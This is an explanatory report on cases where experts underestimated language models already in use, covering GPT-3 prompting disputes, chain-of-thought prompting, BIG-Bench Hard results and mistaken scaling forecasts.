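# How Experts Have Underestimated AI Systems That Were Already Deployed

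## What it means to underestimate a system that already exists

Someone underestimates an existing AI system when they judge that it cannot do a task that the same system later does without being rebuilt. Since 2020, researchers, forecasters and lawmakers have made this mistake about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This matters because companies and governments rely on such judgements when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Unlike a wrong forecast about a future model, this mistake can be checked when it is made. If someone says that this year's model cannot pass an exam, but it would pass if the request were worded differently, anyone could show the error by trying that wording.

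A language model is a function that takes text, split into small pieces called tokens, and scores every token that might come next. A surrounding program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions or work through problems, and after that the weights stay fixed.

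A deployed system is a trained model that people outside the training team can already use, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Users direct the model with a prompt, the text they give it to continue or answer. They can ask a question plainly, include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or ask for intermediate reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). These choices can change the output a great deal without changing the model's weights. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, extra attempts or light further training. If a model scores 30% on a test and 70% with better elicitation, the difference is the elicitation gap.

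### Four questions behind "can AI do this?"

People who argue about whether AI can do something are often answering different questions:

- Capacity: what can an existing system do under some practicable setup?
- Ordinary use: what does the system do as people commonly use it?
- Uplift: how much better do people do at a task with the system than without it?
- Forecast: what will the next system do?

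What a model can do alone can differ from how much it helps a person. A model may fail to write working malware by itself and still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some, so a tester who measures only the model will miss that help. A model can also answer expert questions correctly without adding anything to the work of someone who already knew the answers. Ordinary use is a poor guide to a model's capacity, because a commercial chatbot includes more than the model. The company may have placed hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, filtered the output and fixed the settings. Someone who tries a task once in a chat window and reports failure may therefore be describing the product accurately but underestimating the model.

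In this report, underestimating a deployed system means believing it can do less than it could with practicable changes to how it is used. Such changes include a better prompt, a calculator or twenty attempts instead of one, but not retraining the model from scratch. Surveys that ask researchers when machines will reach some milestone measure forecasting, which is a separate skill.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

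Gwern Branwen, a writer who got early access to GPT-3 in June 2020, put the central point in a heading, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling means running the model and collecting its output. A prompt may be badly worded or contain too few examples, and the settings that control how the model chooses tokens may be wrong for the task. On this view, one failed prompt doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, because another prompt might work. Gwern compares this to intelligence tests for children. A child is unlikely to score well by accident but can very easily score badly on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means little.

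Gwern argued from experience as well as logic. In a July tweet preserved in the discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), he wrote that for the overwhelming majority of his failures with GPT-3, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post by another early user, likewise concludes that a failed task proves only that the prompt did not work. It adds that even slightly different prompts can produce results of radically different quality.

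One genuine success under one setup is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it can't would require testing every practicable setup, which nobody does. Even with a single prompt at a single setting, chance can hide an ability. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, it will fail five times in a row 77% of the time, and a tester would need 59 straight failures before such a run became less than 5% likely. Some failures also have causes outside the model. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the program that reads off the answer as reasons not to treat one failed test item as a missing capability.

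On its own, though, the maxim is far too permissive. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof of any given theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. A success counts only if it is genuine, and it can fail to be genuine in several ways.

A model can answer questions correctly by luck. If it guesses blindly on a test with four options per question, it will get about a quarter of them right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for this by using the probability that a model answers a given question correctly in one attempt. If that probability is below a tiny bound, the question is effectively out of reach. If it is above a second, higher threshold, set to exclude lucky guesses, the model solves the question reliably. Between the two, results vary widely from one attempt to the next. I think the choice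 of upper threshold inevitably depends on what the user can do with a wrong answer.

A system that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. That is enough for a programmer who can run tests to find the working version, but nearly worthless to a patient who cannot tell good medical advice from bad.

A high score may also show only recall if the test questions and their answers were in the training text. Testers can address this by writing new questions. Researchers who tested GPT-4 on causal reasoning found that the model had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects.

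The prompt can also supply the answer. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct reply is no evidence that the model can add. Real cases are less obvious. One user found a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real", which looked like an ability to recognise nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis then asked GPT-3 sensible questions with a similar prompt, and it sometimes gave the same reply, so some of the apparent skill came from the prompt's invitation to use the phrase.

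### A definition that a test can check

Long before language models existed, psychologists distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if gravity did not exist, but they stare measurably longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. They know that objects need support, but their hands are too clumsy to show it.

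Firestone's other example shows, by contrast, that a failure can be good evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. This failure was meaningful evidence because the researchers had made a fair attempt to remove the obstacle. A null result, meaning a test in which a model fails or shows no effect, is better evidence the harder the testers worked to remove obstacles that had nothing to do with the capability.

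Philosophers who study machine learning have turned this into a definition by adapting an old account of human ability, in which a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions (prompt, settings, tools), its output reliably succeeds across a range of questions when that output is directed at the task. "Directed at the task" stands in for trying and assumes nothing about intentions or consciousness. A tester can check whether output is directed at the task by changing the input. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "plus" is replaced with "the sum of". The model instructed to print 57 fails this check because it also prints 57 for 24 and 34.

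The condition also excludes refusals. A model that declines to write a phishing email has not attempted the task, so the tester sets that output aside. If very few attempts remain, the tester learns little about whether the model can do the task. The check has two weaknesses. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the right answer. Also, two quite different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

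Other definitions are stricter. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives minor rewording. Averaging over prompts suits a buyer who wants dependable results better than it suits a safety tester, because a model that succeeds with only one prompt in fifty could fall below the baseline even though anyone who finds that prompt can use it every time. The paper calls a capability below this threshold latent if prompting or direct intervention on the model's internal states can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. In these terms, experts underestimate a deployed system when they mistake a latent capability for an absent one.

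### Which cases count

Stories about experts whom AI proved wrong are plentiful, and many of them are really about forecasts. To count as an underestimate of an existing system, a case has to meet three conditions:

1. An expert made a dated judgement about a system that one can identify.
2. The same trained model later did the task.
3. The means that made the difference were cheap, or were available when the expert spoke.

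A case is clean if it meets all three. It is mixed if the judgement concerned an existing system but something makes the comparison unclear, for example if developers altered the model between the judgement and the success, or if further training may have taught the skill instead of bringing it out. It is outside if the success belongs to a different system, or if the expert was talking about the future. Two famous episodes from board games show how much the classification depends on the dates.

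AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, had expected Fan to win, and he recalled in Scientific American that players had felt professional level was still ten years or so away. After DeepMind published its results in January 2016, professionals analysed them and gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world (University of Toronto, *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*). In February, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He thought the October program was slightly weaker than he was and said it had not had enough time to improve. On the eve of the match he was less sure of a clean sweep but still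 sure of winning (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*), and AlphaGo then won four of the five games.

But AlphaGo was no longer the program that had played Fan in October. DeepMind (2017) later rated that version at about 3100 on the Elo scale, which measures relative strength in competitive games, and the version that played Lee at about 3700. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97%. Lee may well have read the October games correctly but misjudged how far the program could come in five months. Even its developers were unsure of that. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that the team did not know its current ability against a player of Lee's strength. The case is mixed because a much stronger AlphaGo probably did exist by the time Lee spoke, but he had only seen the older one play,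 and nobody outside DeepMind could try the new one.

The other episode is older and falls outside this definition altogether. In December 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" (Dreyfus, 1965). He pointed to a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, later arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game under Dreyfus's own words. He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

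Dreyfus was right about the dates. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker) puts the start of the program's development in mid-November 1966, eleven months after the RAND paper. In reply to Dreyfus, Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether he would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. That is a fair objection to Dreyfus's larger argument, which used the weakness of existing programs to conclude that significant progress would need an entirely different kind of computer. However, that conclusion was a forecast rather than a claim about a system that already existed.

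According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, an earlier MIT program by Alan Kotok and fellow students could beat amateurs by 1962. If so, Dreyfus's sentence was already false when he published it, because he had overlooked a program rather than dismissed one that others later got to perform better. Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack VI, earned a tournament rating of 1400 in 1967, about the level of a good high-school player.

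Dreyfus had a stronger case when he criticized people for overestimating existing systems. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who told a meeting of philosophers in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus traced Wiener's optimism to claims about the Newell, Shaw and Simon program, which still had bugs and played poorly in its few recorded games. Identifying an overestimate requires the same evidence as identifying an underestimate: a date, an identifiable system and a record of what it did.

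## Few-shot prompts and chain of thought, 2020 to 2022

Until 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model's weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. To have GPT-3 translate, they wrote dozens of French sentences, each followed by its English translation, and ended with an untranslated French sentence. The most likely continuation of such a prompt is an English translation of the last sentence.

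"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested GPT-3 on most tasks in three ways: with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
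| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Someone who tested GPT-3 on WebQuestions without examples in the prompt would have seen it answer only about a third as many questions as it could with them. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike most of the training text. With examples, GPT-3 beat the 37.4% scored by an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the task.

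The purpose of the examples is clearer in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. Nothing in the text indicates that the next word must be the last, so a model that just continues the text gives some probability to words that would extend the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank questions and put a series of solved ones in the prompt to show that the answer was exactly one word. One example was not enough to establish the pattern, and GPT-3 did worse with it than with none. With many examples, even a 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion weights. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on LAMBADA as a reason to doubt that larger models would bring further progress.

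A few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so GPT-3 must have learned the vocabulary in training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples often serve only to indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. If so, a well-worded prompt without examples should work about as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

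On the larger of the two, OpenAI's original zero-shot wording scored 18.7, and ten examples in OpenAI's format raised that to 27.9. Reynolds and McDonell's prompt, which contained only "French:", the sentence and "English:", scored 33.3. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as an earlier part of the same story.

The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for a model of presumably the same size, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat through the public interface. On the smaller model, the colon prompt scored slightly lower than a prompt with ten examples. But Reynolds and McDonell showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its own model could do without examples, and that changing the prompt's punctuation and layout improved its performance.

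### The verdicts of summer 2020

People outside OpenAI were meanwhile forming their own opinions, usually from a handful of questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, found that the model did well on trivia and on much of what people call common sense. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that a toaster is heavier than a mouse. He then moved on to questions that no normal person would ask. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense, or that it didn't know the answer.

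Lacker had used the prompt that OpenAI recommended for question answering. It contained five questions, on subjects such as presidents and baseball, each followed by a confident factual answer. Nothing in it suggested that any other kind of reply was possible. Lacker pointed this out and warned that a different prompt could change the model's behaviour drastically. But in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion from the same period, one commenter complained that people kept linking to Lacker's post as proof that the model was stupid.

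Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied by changing the prompt. He added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the question about bonks. Arram Sabeti, another early user, was surprised and tested the idea further. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti (2020) reported that the model gave "yo" a probability of 36% as the first token of its answer. The second most likely token, at 17.5%, was "A", which would have led to the invented answer "A quoit has two bonks."

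With a longer prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of Sabeti's 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were about information that the model could not have had, such as the password to Larry Page's email account, so "yo be real" was a reasonable reply.

Those totals somewhat overstate how well the prompt worked. Early on, GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the corrected answer. He also left out of the totals eight sensible questions that he had worded like the nonsense examples. GPT-3 wrongly rejected six of them, including "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled an example about rocks learning the piano, so the model was partly reacting to familiar words. Davis used a similar prompt that also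 allowed the answer "I don't know". In 2022 he got that answer when he asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. He judged that the prompt sorted questions better than chance but certainly not reliably.

Lacker was right about how GPT-3 behaved with the recommended prompt, but Cammarata's reply showed that his conclusion was wrong as a claim about what the model could do.

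Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reached a much harsher verdict in August 2020, in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Davis and Marcus judged how GPT-3 continued the beginnings of short stories. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained suit trousers notices a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear it to court. When a dining table would not fit through a doorway, GPT-3 had its owner saw the door in half.

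Marcus and Davis had good evidence for their conclusion that nobody could trust what GPT-3 wrote. They also concluded that the model had learned correlations between words "and nothing more", which is a claim about what GPT-3 was capable of and needs stronger evidence than a list of failures.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full record that Marcus and Davis published alongside the article, makes the second conclusion look weaker. It lists 157 tests, of which they marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded every prompt that the game continued sensibly, which removed only successes, and they didn't count how many they discarded.

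Marcus and Davis ran nearly every prompt at two settings. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 always picks the token it scores highest, while the other setting allowed some randomness. The story in which the door is sawed in half came from temperature zero. At the other setting, the owner took the table apart instead, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Their article also mocked a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, which had switched to the history of a cremation association. At temperature zero, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which was also marked as a success. The article did not mention either of the successful versions.

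GPT-3 failed the grape juice story at both settings, but Marcus and Davis found a prompt that worked. They explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, told the story, and offered two options. GPT-3 chose "safe". They expected GPT-3's defenders to emphasize this result, and replied that users can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That is a serious objection for users who don't already know the answer, but it has no bearing on whether the model contains the information.

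Still, one correct choice out of two options is poor evidence that it does. Changing the ingredient is a better test, and the record includes one for the original story. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after drinking grape juice. Marcus and Davis marked the first three as successes, but the story's ominous build-up may have determined all four endings regardless of the drink. If so, they sometimes overrated GPT-3 as well as underrating it.

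The blogger Scott Alexander gave the 2022 version of GPT-3 six of the prompts it had previously failed, and it answered four correctly. In June 2022, Davis and Marcus ran their own retest of 80 examples, reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), because repeating only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. The model succeeded on half, compared with 45% in 2020, but did worse on at least one example. The 2020 model had correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two left and three joined, while the 2022 model counted five. The retest used a newer model, text-davinci-002, with the old prompts and default settings, so it doesn't show how much the 2020 model's results would have improved with better prompts.

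### Writing out the steps

Some of Lacker's questions had exposed a different weakness, which was difficulty carrying out several operations in a row. GPT-3 correctly wrote a line of code to reverse a list, but when he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers itself, it put them in the wrong order. When he asked what was left in a box of two shoes and a pencil after someone removed one shoe, it listed only a shoe. Lacker compared this to a limited short-term memory. Rewording the instruction does little to fix this difficulty.

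Chain of thought gets around this by having the model write down its intermediate results. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the method its name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and illustrated it with an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? After an example that gave only a final number, the model answered 27. When the example included its working, the model produced working too:

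1. The cafeteria had 23 apples originally.
2. It used 20, so it had 23 − 20 = 3.
3. It bought 6 more, so it has 3 + 6 = 9.
4. The answer is 9.

Writing out the steps helps because it spreads the work over more tokens. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the text passes through all of them, in order, once for each token the model produces, whether that token is a comma or the solution to an equation. To answer the apple problem straight away, the model must subtract and add within a single pass. If it writes "3" first, it can read that figure on later passes and has only one addition left to do. Gwern makes the same point in *NN Inner Monologue*, where he argues that a model like GPT-3 has no separate working memory and so has to use its own output as one. People rarely show their working in ordinary prose, so a model that imitates ordinary prose will answer immediately unless the prompt steers it towards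 showing its working.

Smaller steps are also easier to get right, which matters a great deal when a problem takes several. If a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. With five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% increases that chance from 59% to 95%.

Extra passes alone do not help, however. Wei and colleagues also had a model write a row of dots, about as long as the equation would have been, before its answer. The dots gave it more computation but nothing useful to read back, and its score was about the same as without them.

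### Who found it first

Users had come across the method about a year and a half before Wei's paper. According to Gwern, AI Dungeon players discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3, which failed most multiplication problems when asked directly, could solve some of them if a character in the story worked through them in dialogue. Reynolds and McDonell credit one such player, KaryoKleptid on Twitter, and Zachary Robertson, who wrote up a more deliberate attempt.

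In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, Robertson tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first asked it to describe a method in two steps, then ran two copies, one to take the first number off the list and one to keep the running total. This worked after two retries, despite trouble with large sums, and Robertson admitted that he had almost given up several times. One reader remarked that in demonstrations like this, the person writing the prompt does much of the work. Another pasted in the opening question and got a useless answer. The experiment showed that GPT-3 could carry out the parts of a procedure, but it was weaker evidence that GPT-3 could organise them alone.

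Wei and colleagues later ran controlled comparisons, mainly on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and compared prompts that showed the reasoning with prompts that showed only the answers. Showing the reasoning raised the share of problems solved from 15.6% to 46.9% with text-davinci-002, and from 17.9% to 56.9% with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that the public could not yet use. Small models did not improve, and many got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. Anyone who had tried the method only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

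Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then showed that the worked examples were not essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let text-davinci-002 write its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the final number. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The wording mattered, since "Don't think. Just feel." left the MultiArith score almost unchanged. Both methods change only the prompt and not the model's weights, so the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* classes them, along with few-shot prompting, as in-context learning.

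The software designer Andy Matuschak points out in his notes that the chain-of-thought paper came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so researchers learned only then that a model already in public use was much more capable than they had thought. He took this as a warning about safety testing, because if it could happen once, it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release.

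Text-davinci-002 was a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and some of the improvement came from that training. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, and on MultiArith the same sentence raised its score from about 3% to about 20%. So the 2020 model had an ability that did not show up when people asked it plain questions, but the impressive scores of 2022 required both the prompt and the later training. Players of a text game had found the essential idea within two months of the GPT-3 paper and published it in forum posts and screenshots, but researchers did not establish how much it helped until 2022.

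### Tasks chosen because models had failed them

The clearest test of how much existing models had been underestimated came in October 2022. BIG-Bench was a collection of more than 200 tasks from several hundred researchers, many of whom hoped to find something language models could not do. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out the 23 tasks on which no previously evaluated model had beaten the average human rater. They called this selection BIG-Bench Hard. Its tasks include tracking objects as people swap them, working out a date from a short description, and deciding whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point.

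Earlier evaluations had used few-shot prompts with answers only. Suzgun and colleagues repeated them, then added written reasoning to the three examples for each task. One model they tested was Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code and offered to outside users. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 73.9% with the added reasoning, while the average human rater scored 67.7%. Codex beat the average rater on 5 of the 23 tasks with answers only and on 17 with reasoning. PaLM also improved, but it beat the average rater on only 10 tasks with reasoning.

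On these tasks, the comparison isolates the effect of the prompt. The same model, with the same weights, answered the same questions twice, and adding reasoning to the examples raised its score from below the human average to above it. Codex beat the human average on five other tasks without any reasoning in the examples, and its improvement over the earlier evaluations on those five may come simply from being a newer model.

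The comparison with humans also calls for caution, because the average rater was an ordinary person answering unusual questions, not a specialist, and the best raters averaged about 94%, far above Codex. Scores on a few tasks hardly improved. On some tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, models had never been held back by an inability to reason in steps.

### Two extrapolations

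Meanwhile, two groups of researchers estimated how large a model would have to be to solve mathematical problems. Both assumed that people would keep using models as they did in 2021.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had created GSM8K for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on about 7,500 of its problems, and the largest solved roughly a third of the test questions. Accuracy rose by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. They extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the questions, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

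They called this extrapolation naive and used it to argue for a better method. They had trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions. GPT-3 wrote 100 attempts at each problem and the verifier chose one, which raised the score to about 55%. They had also seen that written reasoning helped, since their models produced full solutions and a version trained to give only the answer did far worse. But their extrapolation assumed that models would still be fine-tuned on a few thousand solutions and given one attempt at each problem.

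Dan Hendrycks and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which GPT-3 scored about 5% and their best fine-tuned model about 7%. They calculated that if the scaling trend held, a model would need around 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%, which they called impractical. When they had their models write a solution before the answer, accuracy fell, as Wei and colleagues later found with small models. Forecasters also expected slow progress on this test.

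The arithmetic of these estimates makes them fragile. Both assume that accuracy grows in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of weights)

Here b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in size adds. Cobbe's figures, 33% at 1.75 × 10¹¹ weights and 80% at 10¹⁶, imply a b of about 10. For MATH, the implied b is only about 1.3, so each additional point requires most of another tenfold increase. A better method of using the model raises a, which shifts the entire line up. With b at 10, a new prompt that adds 30 points, roughly the gain Wei and colleagues got from text-davinci-002, would equal a thousandfold increase in size. An extrapolation can therefore have the right slope and still be wrong about the size needed by many orders of magnitude.

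Cobbe's estimate proved wrong mainly because prompting improved. In March 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had Codex write 40 chains of thought for every problem and took the most common answer, a method they called self-consistency. Without any training on GSM8K problems, Codex solved 78% of them this way, close to the 80% that was supposed to require 10¹⁶ weights. However, Codex was a different model from the GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned, and its training on code probably helped. Later gains came from new training. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023. By the end of that year, Bingbin Liu and colleagues had reached 81.5% with two models of just 1.3 billion weights each, one to write solutions and one to choose among them, after training them on millions of synthetic problems.

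Prompting alone was not nearly enough for MATH. PaLM scored 8.8% with worked examples in its prompt. In June 2022, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google presented Minerva, which was PaLM after further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It reached 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% when they took the most common of many answers. Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹ weights, and it passed the score that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated would take 10³⁵. Their forecast was badly wrong, but they were right that the models of the time were poor at competition mathematics. No prompt found in 2021 or 2022 made those models good at it.

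### When the prompt became the default

By 2023, according to Gwern, developers were routinely training models on reasoning written by other models. OpenAI took this further in September 2024 with o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of thought that led to correct answers. Such "reasoning models", still new at the time, work through a problem at length before answering, without being asked to. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Whether "reasoning" is the right word for what these models do remains unsettled.

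Telling a model to think step by step, which once quadrupled a score, has become nearly redundant. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues asked a range of models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each. The instruction raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by about three percentage points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount. These models took 20 to 80% longer to answer. Older kinds of model still gained on average, but less than in 2022, partly because many of them now wrote out some reasoning unprompted.

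Reasoning still matters as much as ever. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that frontier models solve half of the problems that take a person about three minutes if they have to answer without reasoning first. The estimate is listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's site. A tester who demands an immediate answer, or cuts the output off after a few hundred tokens, can therefore still underestimate a current model, as people underestimated GPT-3.

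## Published failures that were tested again, 2022 to 2025

By 2022 some critics were arguing that language models lacked certain abilities in principle, whatever the prompt. One genuine success by any model of the relevant kind is enough to refute such a claim. But a newer model's success doesn't show that the critics misjudged the older one, so it matters which model a retest used.

### An object on a moving table

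In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed no text in the world explains this, and concluded that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

The example fits a broader view LeCun set out in the same interview. He argued that babies learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it, and that people give language far too much weight as a basis for intelligence. He thought a driver with no model of the world would have to go over a cliff thousands of times before learning to avoid it.

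Even if nobody has written the rule down, his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone, because text can imply a rule without stating it. A model that has picked up what happens to things resting on other things can more easily predict stories in which waiters carry trays and trucks carry furniture.

GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on text, later answered the question correctly when users asked it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year after LeCun's prediction. LeCun was wrong about what text can teach, but this case doesn't meet the definition of underestimating a deployed system, because he was talking about all future models and both of these were newer than the interview. The retest was also weak evidence, since "it moves with the table" is easy to guess. A proper test would change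 the scene, for instance by hanging the object from the ceiling just above the table.

### Nonsense questions in The Economist

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in The Economist how he and David Bender had questioned GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it could not tell that it didn't know what it was talking about.

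Lacker had found the same weakness two years earlier and got the same reply. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a user called rictic told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and otherwise to answer it. With that instruction, the model often distinguished nonsense questions from real ones. One reader noticed that rictic had left out the question about the Channel. Another replied that the question has a real answer, about 11 hours, because an asylum seeker once walked through the Channel Tunnel.

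The best objection in the discussion concerned what the instruction gives away. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that has had no warning should start out thinking one very unlikely. A commenter guessed at a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the warning and 1 in 3 with it. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that makes:

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

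A model that starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense needs evidence favouring nonsense by a factor of about 40,000 to become 80% sure that it is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1). If it starts from a 1 in 3 chance, it needs a factor of 8. Crude clues, such as a sentence that mentions both Obama and prime numbers, might provide that smaller factor. On this argument, Hofstadter's test, which GPT-3 failed, was harder than rictic's.

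Davis's test suggests that GPT-3 also used another crude clue, how unusual a question is. The model labeled as nonsense a sensible question about whether any Dutch landscape paintings hang within a mile of a hot dog stand.

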